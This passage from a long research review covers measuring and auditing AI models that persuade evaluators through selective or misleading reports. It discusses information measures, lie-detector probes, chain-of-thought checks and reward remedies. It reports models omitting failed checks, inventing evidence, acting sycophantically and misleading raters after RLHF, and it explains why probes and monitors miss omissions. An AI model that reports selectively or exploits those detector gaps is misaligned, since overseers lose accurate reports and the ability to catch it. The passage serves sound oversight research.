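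Liu used only travellers who were near the threshold for accepting, so the effect would probably be smaller among ordinary customers. A low rate of disagreement in a test like this can mean that few cases were close enough to that threshold for any message to matter.

Before interpreting the results, Liu screened the messages for malfunctions, using six checks for faults such as refusals, repeated boilerplate and leaked internal codes. With default prompts, one model refused or hedged in 56% of its messages, and another leaked internal codes in more than 80%. Without the screening, someone could have mistaken the effects of broken messages for salesmanship, or missed salesmanship because so many messages were broken.

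*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tried something similar with people. Participants chose a book using a search page or a chatbot, were told that some of the products were sponsored, and then chose again. The study also measured whether they valued their book enough to keep it instead of taking a dollar. The chatbot's persuasion changed which books people chose without measurably lowering how much they valued them. A customer satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the effect, which only a comparison between decisions could reveal.

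### Measuring how much a report reveals

The tests so far look at decisions or at single facts. *Mutual information* measures how much a report reveals about the state overall, whatever the reader does with it. It is the reader's average uncertainty before the message minus her average uncertainty afterwards, assuming that she updates correctly. For a yes-or-no state with probability q, the uncertainty in bits is

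H(q) = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At a prior of 0.30, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. The most persuasive policy at a threshold of 0.5 leaves the developer at 50/50 60% of the time and certain the rest of the time. Her uncertainty therefore averages 0.60 bits after the reports, which have revealed 0.28 bits.

| What the model does | Information revealed about the patch |
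|---|---|
| Always gives the decisive result | 0.88 bits |
| Persuades a developer with a threshold of 0.75 | 0.56 bits |
| Persuades a developer with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.28 bits |
| Reports the best two of the five minor checks | 0.13 bits |
| Says nothing | 0 bits |

In Liang and colleagues' data, with the three kinds of scenario equally common, the assistant's claims could carry at most 1.58 bits of information about what it knew. They carried 0.47 bits before training and 0.11 bits afterwards.

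For conversations with several messages, Cheng and You define the conditional version, I(mₜ; ωₜ | Hₜ₋₁), as the information that message mₜ adds about the state ωₜ, given the earlier conversation Hₜ₋₁. The value is low when the model repeats itself or holds back information.

They measured this quantity only indirectly, by calculating how similar in meaning the sender's messages were to one another and treating low similarity as a sign of adaptive disclosure. This is a weak substitute because the calculation never uses the state. For example, "the decisive check passed" and "the decisive check failed" are very similar sentences that report opposite results, while "it compiles" and "the build succeeds" look different but may report the same event.

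*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a measure based on general meaning can fail. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a reader who wanted to guess it. The model's instructions rewarded it when the reader's guess was too high by a set amount, called the bias. The researchers varied only the bias, used 200 numbers for each setting, and estimated the mutual information between number and message. In the standard theory of such games, where the sender can't commit in advance to a rule for choosing messages, the sender names only a broad range even in the most informative outcome, and the ranges get broader as the bias grows.

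Instead, the models mostly announced the true number plus the bias, so a reader who knew this could subtract the bias and recover the number. At the largest bias, 0.12, messages carried about 82% of the maximum information, compared with the 18% the theory allowed. But when the researchers decoded the same messages using only a representation of their general meaning, the messages seemed to reveal almost nothing, because such a representation doesn't preserve the value of a string like "0.0592".

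Their main method, which read the first number in each message, also failed when some models began to answer with ranges. It scored one model's seven precise intervals as a crude division into two. The researchers found the error when they searched the raw messages for correctly stated intervals, without using a statistical model. The equivalent for the patches is to code each report, by hand or with a simple rule, according to which check results it gives, and then calculate the information from those codes.

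Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is. The excess is roughly

(number of states − 1) × (number of message types − 1) ÷ (2 × cases × ln 2)

With two states, 200 patches and 20 types of report, the excess is 0.07 bits, half of what the best-two-of-five policy actually reveals. Testers can estimate the excess by shuffling the states among the reports and repeating the calculation.

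A test for withheld information usually gives a false alarm when the report lacks information that the model never had. The right test compares the information in the report with the information in the model's own estimate when someone asks it directly whether the patch works. If the estimate carries 0.80 bits and the report carries 0.28, the model had information that it left out of the report.

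### Measuring whether beliefs get worse

Mutual information assumes a reader who can decode the message. The advisor that always adds 0.12 to the true number scores almost perfectly, yet a naive reader ends up with an estimate that is 0.12 too high. A measure by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, looks at the reader's actual beliefs instead. They list the relevant facts, each true (1) or false (0), and compare the reader's probabilities with the truth:

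belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance before) ÷ number of the speaker's turns

The distance is the sum of |truth − belief| over all the facts, and a positive score means the conversation left the reader further from the truth. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues between language models for deceptiveness, and this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings. Four other measures, including counts of false statements, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could be due to chance.

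The sum can hide this kind of persuasion. Suppose a broken patch passes two minor checks but fails the decisive one, and the report mentions only the two passes. Before reading it, a naive developer thought each minor check was 52% likely to pass and the decisive check 30% likely, so her total distance from the truth was 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.30 = 1.26. After reading it, she is right about both minor checks but thinks the patch is 63% likely to pass the decisive one. Her total distance has halved to 0.63, even though the report has led her to merge a broken patch. Testers should therefore calculate the score for the decisive fact alone, where it is +0.33.

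Testers should also calculate the reader's distance from the truth on the decisive fact separately for broken patches, because the average over all patches can't be used to detect optimal persuasion of a reader who updates correctly. Under the most persuasive policy, that reader's average distance falls from 0.42 to 0.30, because becoming certain about the rejected patches lowers the average more than larger errors on the others raise it. The average can be used to detect exploitation of a naive reader who sees the best two of five checks, since it rises slightly, to 0.45.

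The measure can miss pure omission. Its formal model assumes a naive listener who usually believes what the speaker says about a fact and draws no conclusion from silence. If the AI reports nothing that bears on the decisive check, the listener's belief about it doesn't change and the score is zero, even when one more sentence would have corrected her.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

Three innocent causes can make a model look persuasive, and each needs its own control.

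Besides comparing good news with bad, testers can check whether a model left out a failure to save space. They remove the length limit and ask for every result that bears on the decision. A model that left out the failure for lack of space will now include it. If the longer report covers all the minor checks but still omits the decisive one, space was not the reason.

To rule out incompetence, testers give the model the same evidence in a fresh conversation and ask whether the patch works. They keep only the broken patches that it correctly identifies as broken. Shapira and colleagues similarly define sycophancy as only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

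Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest testing more than one version of the model. When they asked their prosecutor model whether its invented claims were true, it accepted more of them during the trial than in a neutral setting. Later versions were also worse than earlier ones at recognizing that the same claims were invented. Training may therefore weaken a model's ability to recognize a problem as well as its tendency to report one, and a tester who asks only the trained model could attribute the whole effect to incompetence. If the starting model identifies the broken patches and the trained one doesn't, training has made the model worse in at least one of these ways.

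Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the model's internal probability for a statement and whether it asserts that statement. A model that makes honest mistakes scores low because its claims follow its beliefs. A consistent liar also scores low because its claims reliably contradict its beliefs, but the sign of the correlation distinguishes the two. The index covers only what the model asserts, so a report of only sincere, carefully chosen truths can get a perfect score of 0.

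To check whether a model is only adapting to its reader, testers can vary features of the developer that don't affect approval and measure how much disclosure changes. They might describe her as a beginner or an expert while keeping the approval threshold the same. Some change in length and wording is normal. If the rate at which the model mentions the decisive failure differs by 2 points between beginner and expert but by 29 points between lenient and strict thresholds, ordinary adaptation is a poor explanation for the larger difference.

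Reassuring results also need a control. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' models rarely used the vague strategy from the theory. When the researchers told them how many intervals it involved, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four almost never did. The stronger models therefore had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. They also had no reason to use it, because the reader in this experiment was a statistical procedure that had already adjusted to their habits, and vagueness toward such a reader lowered their payoff. A model that is candid under those conditions may behave differently with a trusting rater, so the tests should include an evaluator whom selective reports can sway.

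### Who should do the reading

Some of these tests need only the text of the reports, while others depend on how a person reacts.

| Test | Does it need human readers? | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate and quality | Yes | Yes, with people (Wen and colleagues); the persuasion benchmark is derived from theory |
| Change of threshold or prior | No | Derived from theory; Betley and colleagues ran a related test |
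| Added decisive fact | No, if a blind reader can recover the fact | A close version (Liang and colleagues) |
| Message against full evidence | Yes | Related versions, with simulated readers (Liu) and with people (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) |
| Information revealed | No | Yes, on models not trained for the task (Hasani Balyani and colleagues) |
| Belief misalignment | Yes | With simulated listeners, checked against human ratings (Abdulhai and colleagues) |

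Most experiments in this field use simulated readers, which are cheap but are poor substitutes for human readers when the question is whether a report would persuade a person. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post a view and say publicly when somebody has changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight language models, playing the poster, judged whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

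Their errors also went in different directions. Exactly half of the replies had persuaded a person, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of all the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80%. That range is as wide as the one from the honest profile to the exploitation of a naive reader, so a tester could get nearly any approval rate by choosing the right simulated developer. Taking a vote among several models would not solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people. For example, they gave less credit than people did to replies that brought in new material.

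Cheng and You's results also vary with the reader. With a single message, the same sender moved a Llama reader by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale and a Mistral reader by 1.48. They had 45 people judge from transcripts whether the simulated reader's changes of mind looked reasonable, but this doesn't show that the same messages would have changed those people's minds.

Simulated readers work better when they start from a person's real initial view. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views before and after they read three comments, and had six models simulate each person, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. When the models were given a person's real initial view, five of the six showed no systematic lean in either direction. They failed when they had to infer that view from the person's age, personality and similar details.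 Even with the real initial view, the simulated views changed more often than people's did but by smaller amounts, and were neutral too often. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Frequent small shifts are a particular problem for tests near an approval threshold, where a small shift can reverse a decision.

Another approach is to give the simulated reader an explicit rule for updating its beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how the beliefs of simulated readers and people change during a conversation. Ordinary prompted models scored 64 for human likeness, while a reader that kept its beliefs in a separate probability model and updated them after each message scored 81. The human reference score was 80. Cheng and colleagues found that large language models can follow an updating rule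 stated in the prompt, such as Bayes' rule or one that neglects the base rate, but small models need extra training.

Readers of this sort are useful for a narrower purpose than imitating the public. A tester can show the same reports to one reader that updates correctly and another that takes every fact at face value, then measure how much more the second approves. If the naive reader approves 76% of patches and the correct one approves none, the reports depend on the reader's naivety to win approval. Finding out how many real developers are that naive requires testing real developers, and the testers should record each developer's estimate of the probability that the patch works before she reads the report.

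## Detecting persuasion when the facts are not known

Tests with a known evidence set work because the testers have a complete record of what the model saw. An auditor of a deployed model rarely has that record and may have only the model's reports. Sometimes she can also learn how the approved work turned out, and sometimes the company lets her examine the model itself.

### Reports alone

A bank that rejects a loan application may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and a decision usually has many valid ones. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had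 identified as male. The bank had said it prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her the second explanation.

Their formal definition follows the same idea. Given the models, the methods for generating explanations and a rule for ranking the results, an explanation is cherry-picked if those methods could have produced another that ranks higher.

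Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. With the full code, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule, the auditor could rerun everything. If the stated rule favoured explanations close to the applicant's actual data, the rerun exposed the selection. If the rule favoured changing few features, so many explanations tied that the rerun showed nothing wrong in the first ten cases and exposed the provider in only eight of the first 100. A provider can also look at the explanations first and then announce a rule that ranks its preferred one highest.

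Without the seeds, the auditor has to judge by average quality. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run avoided the sensitive features and the other could use any feature. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, so the selected explanations looked better than the ordinary ones. The generating program stops at the first valid explanation it finds, and chance affects which one that is. This random variation was often larger than the effect of the selection. An explanation that hides the role of gender can also score well, because the quality scores measure how short or plausible an explanation is.

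An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better explanation, but she can rule out cherry-picking only by checking every explanation the methods could produce.

These experiments used classifiers for tabular data, so they don't directly show what happens with written reports. Free text probably makes the auditor's task harder in most respects, since a model can truthfully describe the same work in far more ways and nobody has stated a rule for ranking those descriptions. She can ask a language model for many reports on the same patch, but if the model has learned in training to omit a failed check, most of the new reports will omit it too.

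The earlier example of spot-checked summaries shows how selective reporting can look like competence. Each check is favourable with probability 0.8 for a good summary and 0.4 for a bad one. Suppose one model gets 30% of summaries right, runs three checks and reports the best two. Another gets 74% right and reports two checks at random.

| The report shows | Selective model, 30% good | Honest model, 74% good |
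|---|---|---|
| Two favourable checks | 52% | 52% |
| One of each | 33% | 36% |
| Two unfavourable checks | 15% | 12% |

An auditor who doesn't know how good the summaries are would need more than 1,000 reports to detect the selection reliably, even if she knew both pass rates exactly.

Selection is easier to detect when the model has more checks to choose from. If the first model chose from five checks, 76% of its reports would show two favourable ones. A model that picked at random would reach only 64% even if every summary were good, so about 100 reports would usually expose the selection. Hinns and colleagues describe a similar case in which a provider claims to use a simple linear model but gives explanations that imply a pattern no linear model can produce. In both cases, the auditor needs outside knowledge of what honest reporting could look like.

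Software that looks for signs of deception in the wording does poorly when most of the text is true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested such software on human accounts that mixed lies with truth. A language model that had been 79% accurate on fabricated statements was 56% accurate on these. It still recognized 76% of the truthful accounts but caught only 35% of the deceptive ones, down from 78%. Even those deceptive accounts contained lies, whereas a purely selective report contains none. Researchers have also concentrated on the easier problem of detecting fabrication. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that 64% of the reports it reviewed studied fabrication, and it calls for more work on omissions.

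### Following up approved work

Suppose an auditor follows up 200 patches that a developer merged after reading the model's reports, and 78 of them prove good. The developer's approval threshold is 50%. If her beliefs had matched the real frequencies, every merged patch would have had at least an even chance of working, so at least 100 good ones would be expected. The shortfall in standard errors is

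(100 − 78) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 22 ÷ 7.07 = 3.1

If the true share of good patches were 50%, the probability of finding 78 or fewer among the 200 would be about 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 33% to 46%, entirely below the 50% threshold. With equal stakes, the developer would have done better to reject all 200.

The observed share of 39% is what a naive reader gets when a model reports the best two of five checks. A developer who is too optimistic about honest but weak evidence could get the same result. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor can compare the same developer's approvals on similar tasks before and after a model update. If the share of approved patches that are good falls while the reports are just as reassuring, the reports have become less informative.

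Finding that 50% or more of the approved patches work doesn't rule out persuasion, because the most persuasive policy against a developer who updates correctly produces exactly 50%. The auditor would have more reason to suspect the model if about half of the patches approved by developers with a 50% threshold worked, and about three quarters of those approved by developers with a 75% threshold. If the model had conclusive evidence and reported it honestly, nearly all the patches approved by either group would work.

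Follow-up data have several biases. Suppose the developer merged 300 patches but the auditor learned the outcome of only 200. If at least 72 of the other 100 worked, the overall share reaches 50% and the finding no longer holds. This could easily happen if people report failures but not successes. The opposite bias arises when faults take months to appear, or when developers repair a patch after merging it and then record it as good. Outcome labels are also worthless if they come from people who relied on the same report. The auditor can avoid much of this by picking approved patches at random and testing them thoroughly herself.

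She also needs the right threshold. If the developer gains more than about 1.6 times as much from a good merge as they lose from a bad one, merging at 39% was the right decision. Patches from the same project tend to fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent patches would. With ten projects of 20 patches each and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a project, the 200 patches provide about as much evidence as 69 independent ones, and the shortfall drops from 3.1 standard errors to 1.8.

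Asking evaluators how confident they are helps show where their beliefs went wrong. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval led readers to accept more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. When evaluators judged programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence. The researchers warn against treating these confidence ratings as true probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%.

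### Looking inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict a property such as whether a statement is false. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an AUROC of 0.993 for a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. They built the probe from the difference in the model's activity between "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues replaced this simple comparison with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Their version also worked on the sleeper agent, but it was not much better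 than guessing on their own approval-trained model.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that detectors tested on planted deception may miss deception that arises unintentionally. Flaws in the paper's training setup suggest another explanation for the probe's failure. On the question task, the model usually hadn't seen the text it needed to answer correctly, so it may not have known that its answers were wrong. On the programming task, it may not have known which programs would fail harder tests. If so, the probe had no such knowledge to detect. The sleeper agent, whose deception was planted, had to recognize its trigger in order to misbehave. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe would catch a model that knows a check failed and doesn't report it.

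*Did you lie?* (2026) handles this problem better. The researchers tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie and verified from the models' written reasoning that they held the hidden beliefs. Every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did sharply worse on these models. So probes can fail even when the model knows the truth, which supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion despite the doubts about their experiment.

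The discussion so far concerns false statements, but a speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026) makes this point in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputing the suggestion in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that detecting statements the speaker knows are false would also catch all strategic deception. In an American perjury case, a witness named Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had personal accounts.

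Berger trained probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For the question of what industry the chip company Broadcom operates in, for example, the misleading answer is that it originally manufactured LEDs. Berger trained one set of probes on isolated statements and another on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue.

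| Model and probe training | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma, statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Probes trained on statements missed around half of the misleading answers. Probes trained on dialogues did considerably better, although their training data still contained only true and false answers. If 20% of answers were misleading and the rest honest, an answer flagged by the Llama probe trained on statements would have a 37% chance of being misleading, compared with 72% for one flagged by the Llama probe trained on dialogues.

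The improvement may not carry over to selective reports. Some of Berger's misleading answers barely address the question. For example, one answers a question about what a hippopotamus eats with a remark about the prey of African predators. A probe trained on dialogues might flag that answer because it is off topic, but might miss "passes check A", which is a natural answer to a question about a patch. Researchers also wrote all the answers in advance, so the probes were never applied to a misleading answer that a model produced itself.

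Detectors could be trained directly on omissions, but this is still uncommon. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that many probes described as deception probes have in effect learned to detect lies. One reason is how the training replies are labelled. In the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly, so a probe would learn to treat misleading but true answers as honest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a broader set of training prompts covering 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, evasion and partial truth.

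In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained separate probes on omissions, fabrications and exaggerations from the DolusChat dataset, then tested each probe on four sets of lies from another benchmark. No single type of training data worked best on every test set, and combining all three never worked best on any. When trained on fabrications alone, the standard probes averaged an AUROC of 0.47 on Mistral, slightly worse than guessing. On one test set, where models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, these probes scored 0.13 to 0.14, which means they usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. Probes trained on labelled examples from each test set averaged 0.93, so the models' internal activity did distinguish lies from honest answers, but the probes trained on other data had learned the wrong pattern. Because the test sets contained lies, the study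 doesn't show how well any of the probes would catch an omission.

An auditor who doesn't know the facts has to rely on a detector trained on cases where someone knew them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set detectors to catch as many as 99% of the deceptive answers in DolusChat. About a third of the deceptive answers are omissions, so a detector at the 99% setting should catch at least 97% of the omissions. But these detectors were trained on labelled answers of the same kind. When the training data came from other sources, false alarms could rise to levels the researchers call impractical.

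Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, provide some evidence that models represent omission and commission differently. They gave a Llama model pairs of prompts that called for different behaviour and measured the average difference in its internal activity. They then steered the model towards one behaviour or the other by adding a multiple of that difference to its activity as it wrote. In one test, the prompt told the model to be a malicious liar about a user's burnt cake. The model wrote that every country on earth had banned the cake when steered towards commission, and "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?" when steered towards omission.

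The measure used by Huan and colleagues is of limited help for detection. They assumed that omission and commission were opposite ends of one direction, so it separates one kind of lie from the other, whereas an auditor needs to separate a harmful omission from an honest summary. They also instructed the model to lie, and a model that omits a failed check out of a habit reinforced by training may show no such pattern.

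### Asking the model

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An auditor can address an omission by asking about it directly, for example, "Did any check you ran on this patch fail?" If the model falsely answers no, the detector has a statement to assess.

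The researchers also tested whether models admit to lying. Without extra training, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters identified its lies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but small models were close to chance. Models generally did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" They then trained smaller Gemma models to recognize their own lies. On the types of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75.

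A model may leave the cause of its answer out of its explanation because it can't always observe that cause. In some tests, examples taught the model that a star marked the correct option. It then chose a starred wrong option and justified it with plausible arguments about the subject, never mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about what caused the choice, asking the model can't reveal the cause. The same problem can arise in approval training, which can make an omission more common without the model ever representing approval as its reason.

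Persuasion training can also make self-reports worse. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained became worse at recognizing invented claims, especially in the middle of a trial, even though the prompt there required a truthful answer. Any given version of the model recognized later inventions more easily than early ones, so the later ones were not more convincing.

Wei and colleagues gave their models additional training that made them almost perfect at recognizing fabricated evidence, but the number of manipulative or deceptive strategies they used per trial barely changed. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's good answers under questioning that its ordinary reports are honest.

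### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can compare this reasoning with the report. If a failed check appears in the reasoning but not in the report, she has found the omission without testing the patch. In its reasoning, the Old Bailey prosecutor considered testimony that helped the defence, but it didn't mention that testimony to the juror.

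Reasoning that looks honest proves much less. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden strategies in the prompt, the models identified them as forbidden in their reasoning but still used them in their arguments. The reasoning may also leave out what matters. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they solve more problems without visible reasoning.

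This method is especially likely to miss simple omissions because they require little thought. A model that leaves out a failed check out of habit may never mention it in its reasoning.

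## Changing the reward, the evaluator or the market

The persuasion model assumes that the sender's reward depends on the state only through the evaluator's decision, that the evaluator relies on the sender for information, and that there is only one sender. Each remedy in this section changes at least one of these assumptions. None of the experiments counted omissions separately, so this section's conclusions about omissions come mostly from calculation.

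### Penalizing bad strategies

A developer can make the reward depend on how a model persuades as well as on whether it succeeds. Wei and colleagues tried this with their Old Bailey prosecutors after testing two milder measures that did not change the reward.

One intervention was a prompt that defined 31 acceptable strategies and 11 forbidden ones. Before any persuasion training, it reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The other intervention added fine-tuning on 614 sets of arguments that contained no forbidden strategies. The reductions were 19% and 27%, respectively, when the prosecutor model had written these examples, and 45% and 16% when GPT-5.4-mini had written them. Persuasion training then eroded the benefit, although the models fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat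 better than the others.

The reweighting formula predicts this. Prompts and examples lower the starting rate of a behaviour but don't change the reward it earns. In the earlier example, where a pressure of 3 raised omissions from 20% to 83% of reports, halving the starting rate would lower the final rate only to 69%.

The third measure changed the reward to

rise in the juror's belief + formatting bonus − 0.3 × (number of forbidden strategies used)

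The stubborn juror's belief started at 0.1 and could rise by at most 0.9, so the penalty for using three forbidden strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 training steps, the penalty cut the use of forbidden strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Combined with GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the penalty cut their use by 72% and 60.5%, respectively.

The penalty also limited how much more persuasive the models became. With the penalty alone, training increased the average rise in belief by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the original runs. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised these figures to 31% and 48.5%. Some of this reduction is welcome, since part of the original gain came from invented evidence.

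Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what probability to hold. Distortion, which includes inventing and misrepresenting evidence, was harder to remove, possibly because the penalty counted each strategy only once per trial. A prosecutor that had invented one claim could invent five more without further penalty, and with a stubborn juror the first invention may have raised the reward by more than the 0.3 penalty. The same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards, so part of the measured reduction may reflect prosecutors learning distortions that the model didn't detect.

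The forbidden strategies do not include omission, and the acceptable ones include presenting information that confirms what the reader already believes. Penalizing detected distortion may therefore lead a model to omit facts instead, as in the substitution argument. Nobody has checked whether this happened with the prosecutors.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues work out how large a penalty has to be to stop a behaviour from growing. Among all policies that show the behaviour no more often than the starting model, they find the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Training reaches it if developers subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that shows the behaviour:

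λ = (1 ÷ k) × ln(M₁ ÷ M₀), or zero if this is negative

Here k is the optimization pressure. M₁ is the average of e^(k × reward) over the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, and M₀ is the same average over the rest. If omission and disclosure are the only options and omission always earns one unit more, λ is 1 and the rate stays at 20%.

The paper derives this formula for sycophancy, but applying it to omissions shows that penalizing lies can create the need to penalize omissions too. In the earlier example, disclosure, omission and a false claim earn 0, 1 and 2 units at a pressure of 3. If lies go unpunished, they crowd out omissions, and the required omission penalty, λ, is zero. Penalizing each lie by 3 units raises λ to 1.04. With both penalties, the model discloses the failure in 79% of reports, compared with 15% under the lie penalty alone. It omits the failure in 20%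 and almost never lies. Developers therefore have to recalculate λ whenever they change another part of the reward.

Omissions can become subtler even when their total rate stays constant. In the earlier example, where four fifths of omissions were subtle and judges rarely accepted the obvious ones, a correction of 0.63 at a pressure of 1 keeps the overall rate at 20%. But subtle omissions rise from 16% to almost 20% of reports, while obvious ones nearly disappear.

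To apply the correction to omissions, developers would need a detector with access to everything the model saw. The detector would have to identify the facts that matter to the evaluator and determine whether she could learn them from the report. If it recognizes only one kind of omission, which makes up half of the total, a penalty of 1 unit at a pressure of 3 lowers the omission rate only from 83% to 72%, because the model shifts to the other kind. A detector that flags every missing detail would encourage the model to write reports so long that nobody reads them.

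Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with sycophancy, since selective framing can make soft agreement look neutral and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Their correction is also theoretical, and they haven't tested it in training, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. A separate penalty λ for each prompt would be impractical, so they propose a single one for all prompts. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it can still rise on some prompts.

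### Judging after the consequences

A developer could also wait to see how a decision turns out before rewarding the model, so that the reward depends directly on the state. If a merge earned a point only when the patch worked, the most persuasive policy and full disclosure would both earn 30 points per 100 patches. Any deduction for broken merges would then put full disclosure ahead. The developer wouldn't need to detect omissions, because a buyer whose new television lacks a feature she wanted is disappointed whether the assistant lied about the feature or never mentioned it.

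Real consequences can be slow to appear and are sometimes harmful, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. Its main test is a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared two conversations. For ordinary training it made the comparison straight after choosing, and for hindsight training it did so after it was shown how the choice had turned out. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

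A customer's outcome scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama assistant ended with an average outcome score of −0.71, although customers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. With hindsight feedback, the average outcome score was 0.18. Two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on courses, showed the same pattern with a newer Llama model.

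Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of assistants trained in the two ways.

| Result with human shoppers | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here because the study measured how people's decisions turned out. But it didn't separate omissions from lies, and the shoppers had no real need for the products.

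Some consequences come too late to affect the rating. Suppose a merged patch earns 1 point if it still looks sound when the developer rates it and loses 1 point if it has already failed. If a share f of broken patches have failed by then, recommending a broken patch earns 1 − 2f on average, which is positive when fewer than half have failed. Liang and colleagues prove that a rating made with N steps of hindsight misses at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, a rating with 40 steps of hindsight misses at most 1.3%. If γ is 0.99, because the user cares about the distant future, it can miss up to 66%.

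The simulation may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes less accurately, the average score was still 0.12. But this argument covers only errors unrelated to the choice. If a simulator always shows patches with timing faults working well, training rewards the model for getting them merged. The shop was also an easy case, because the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had a listed feature. Simulating the effects of legal advice would be much harder.

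In hindsight, people see only the consequences of the choice they made. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so delayed feedback is better at discouraging a model from overselling than from being too cautious.

### Changing how the evaluator judges

#### Graded scores

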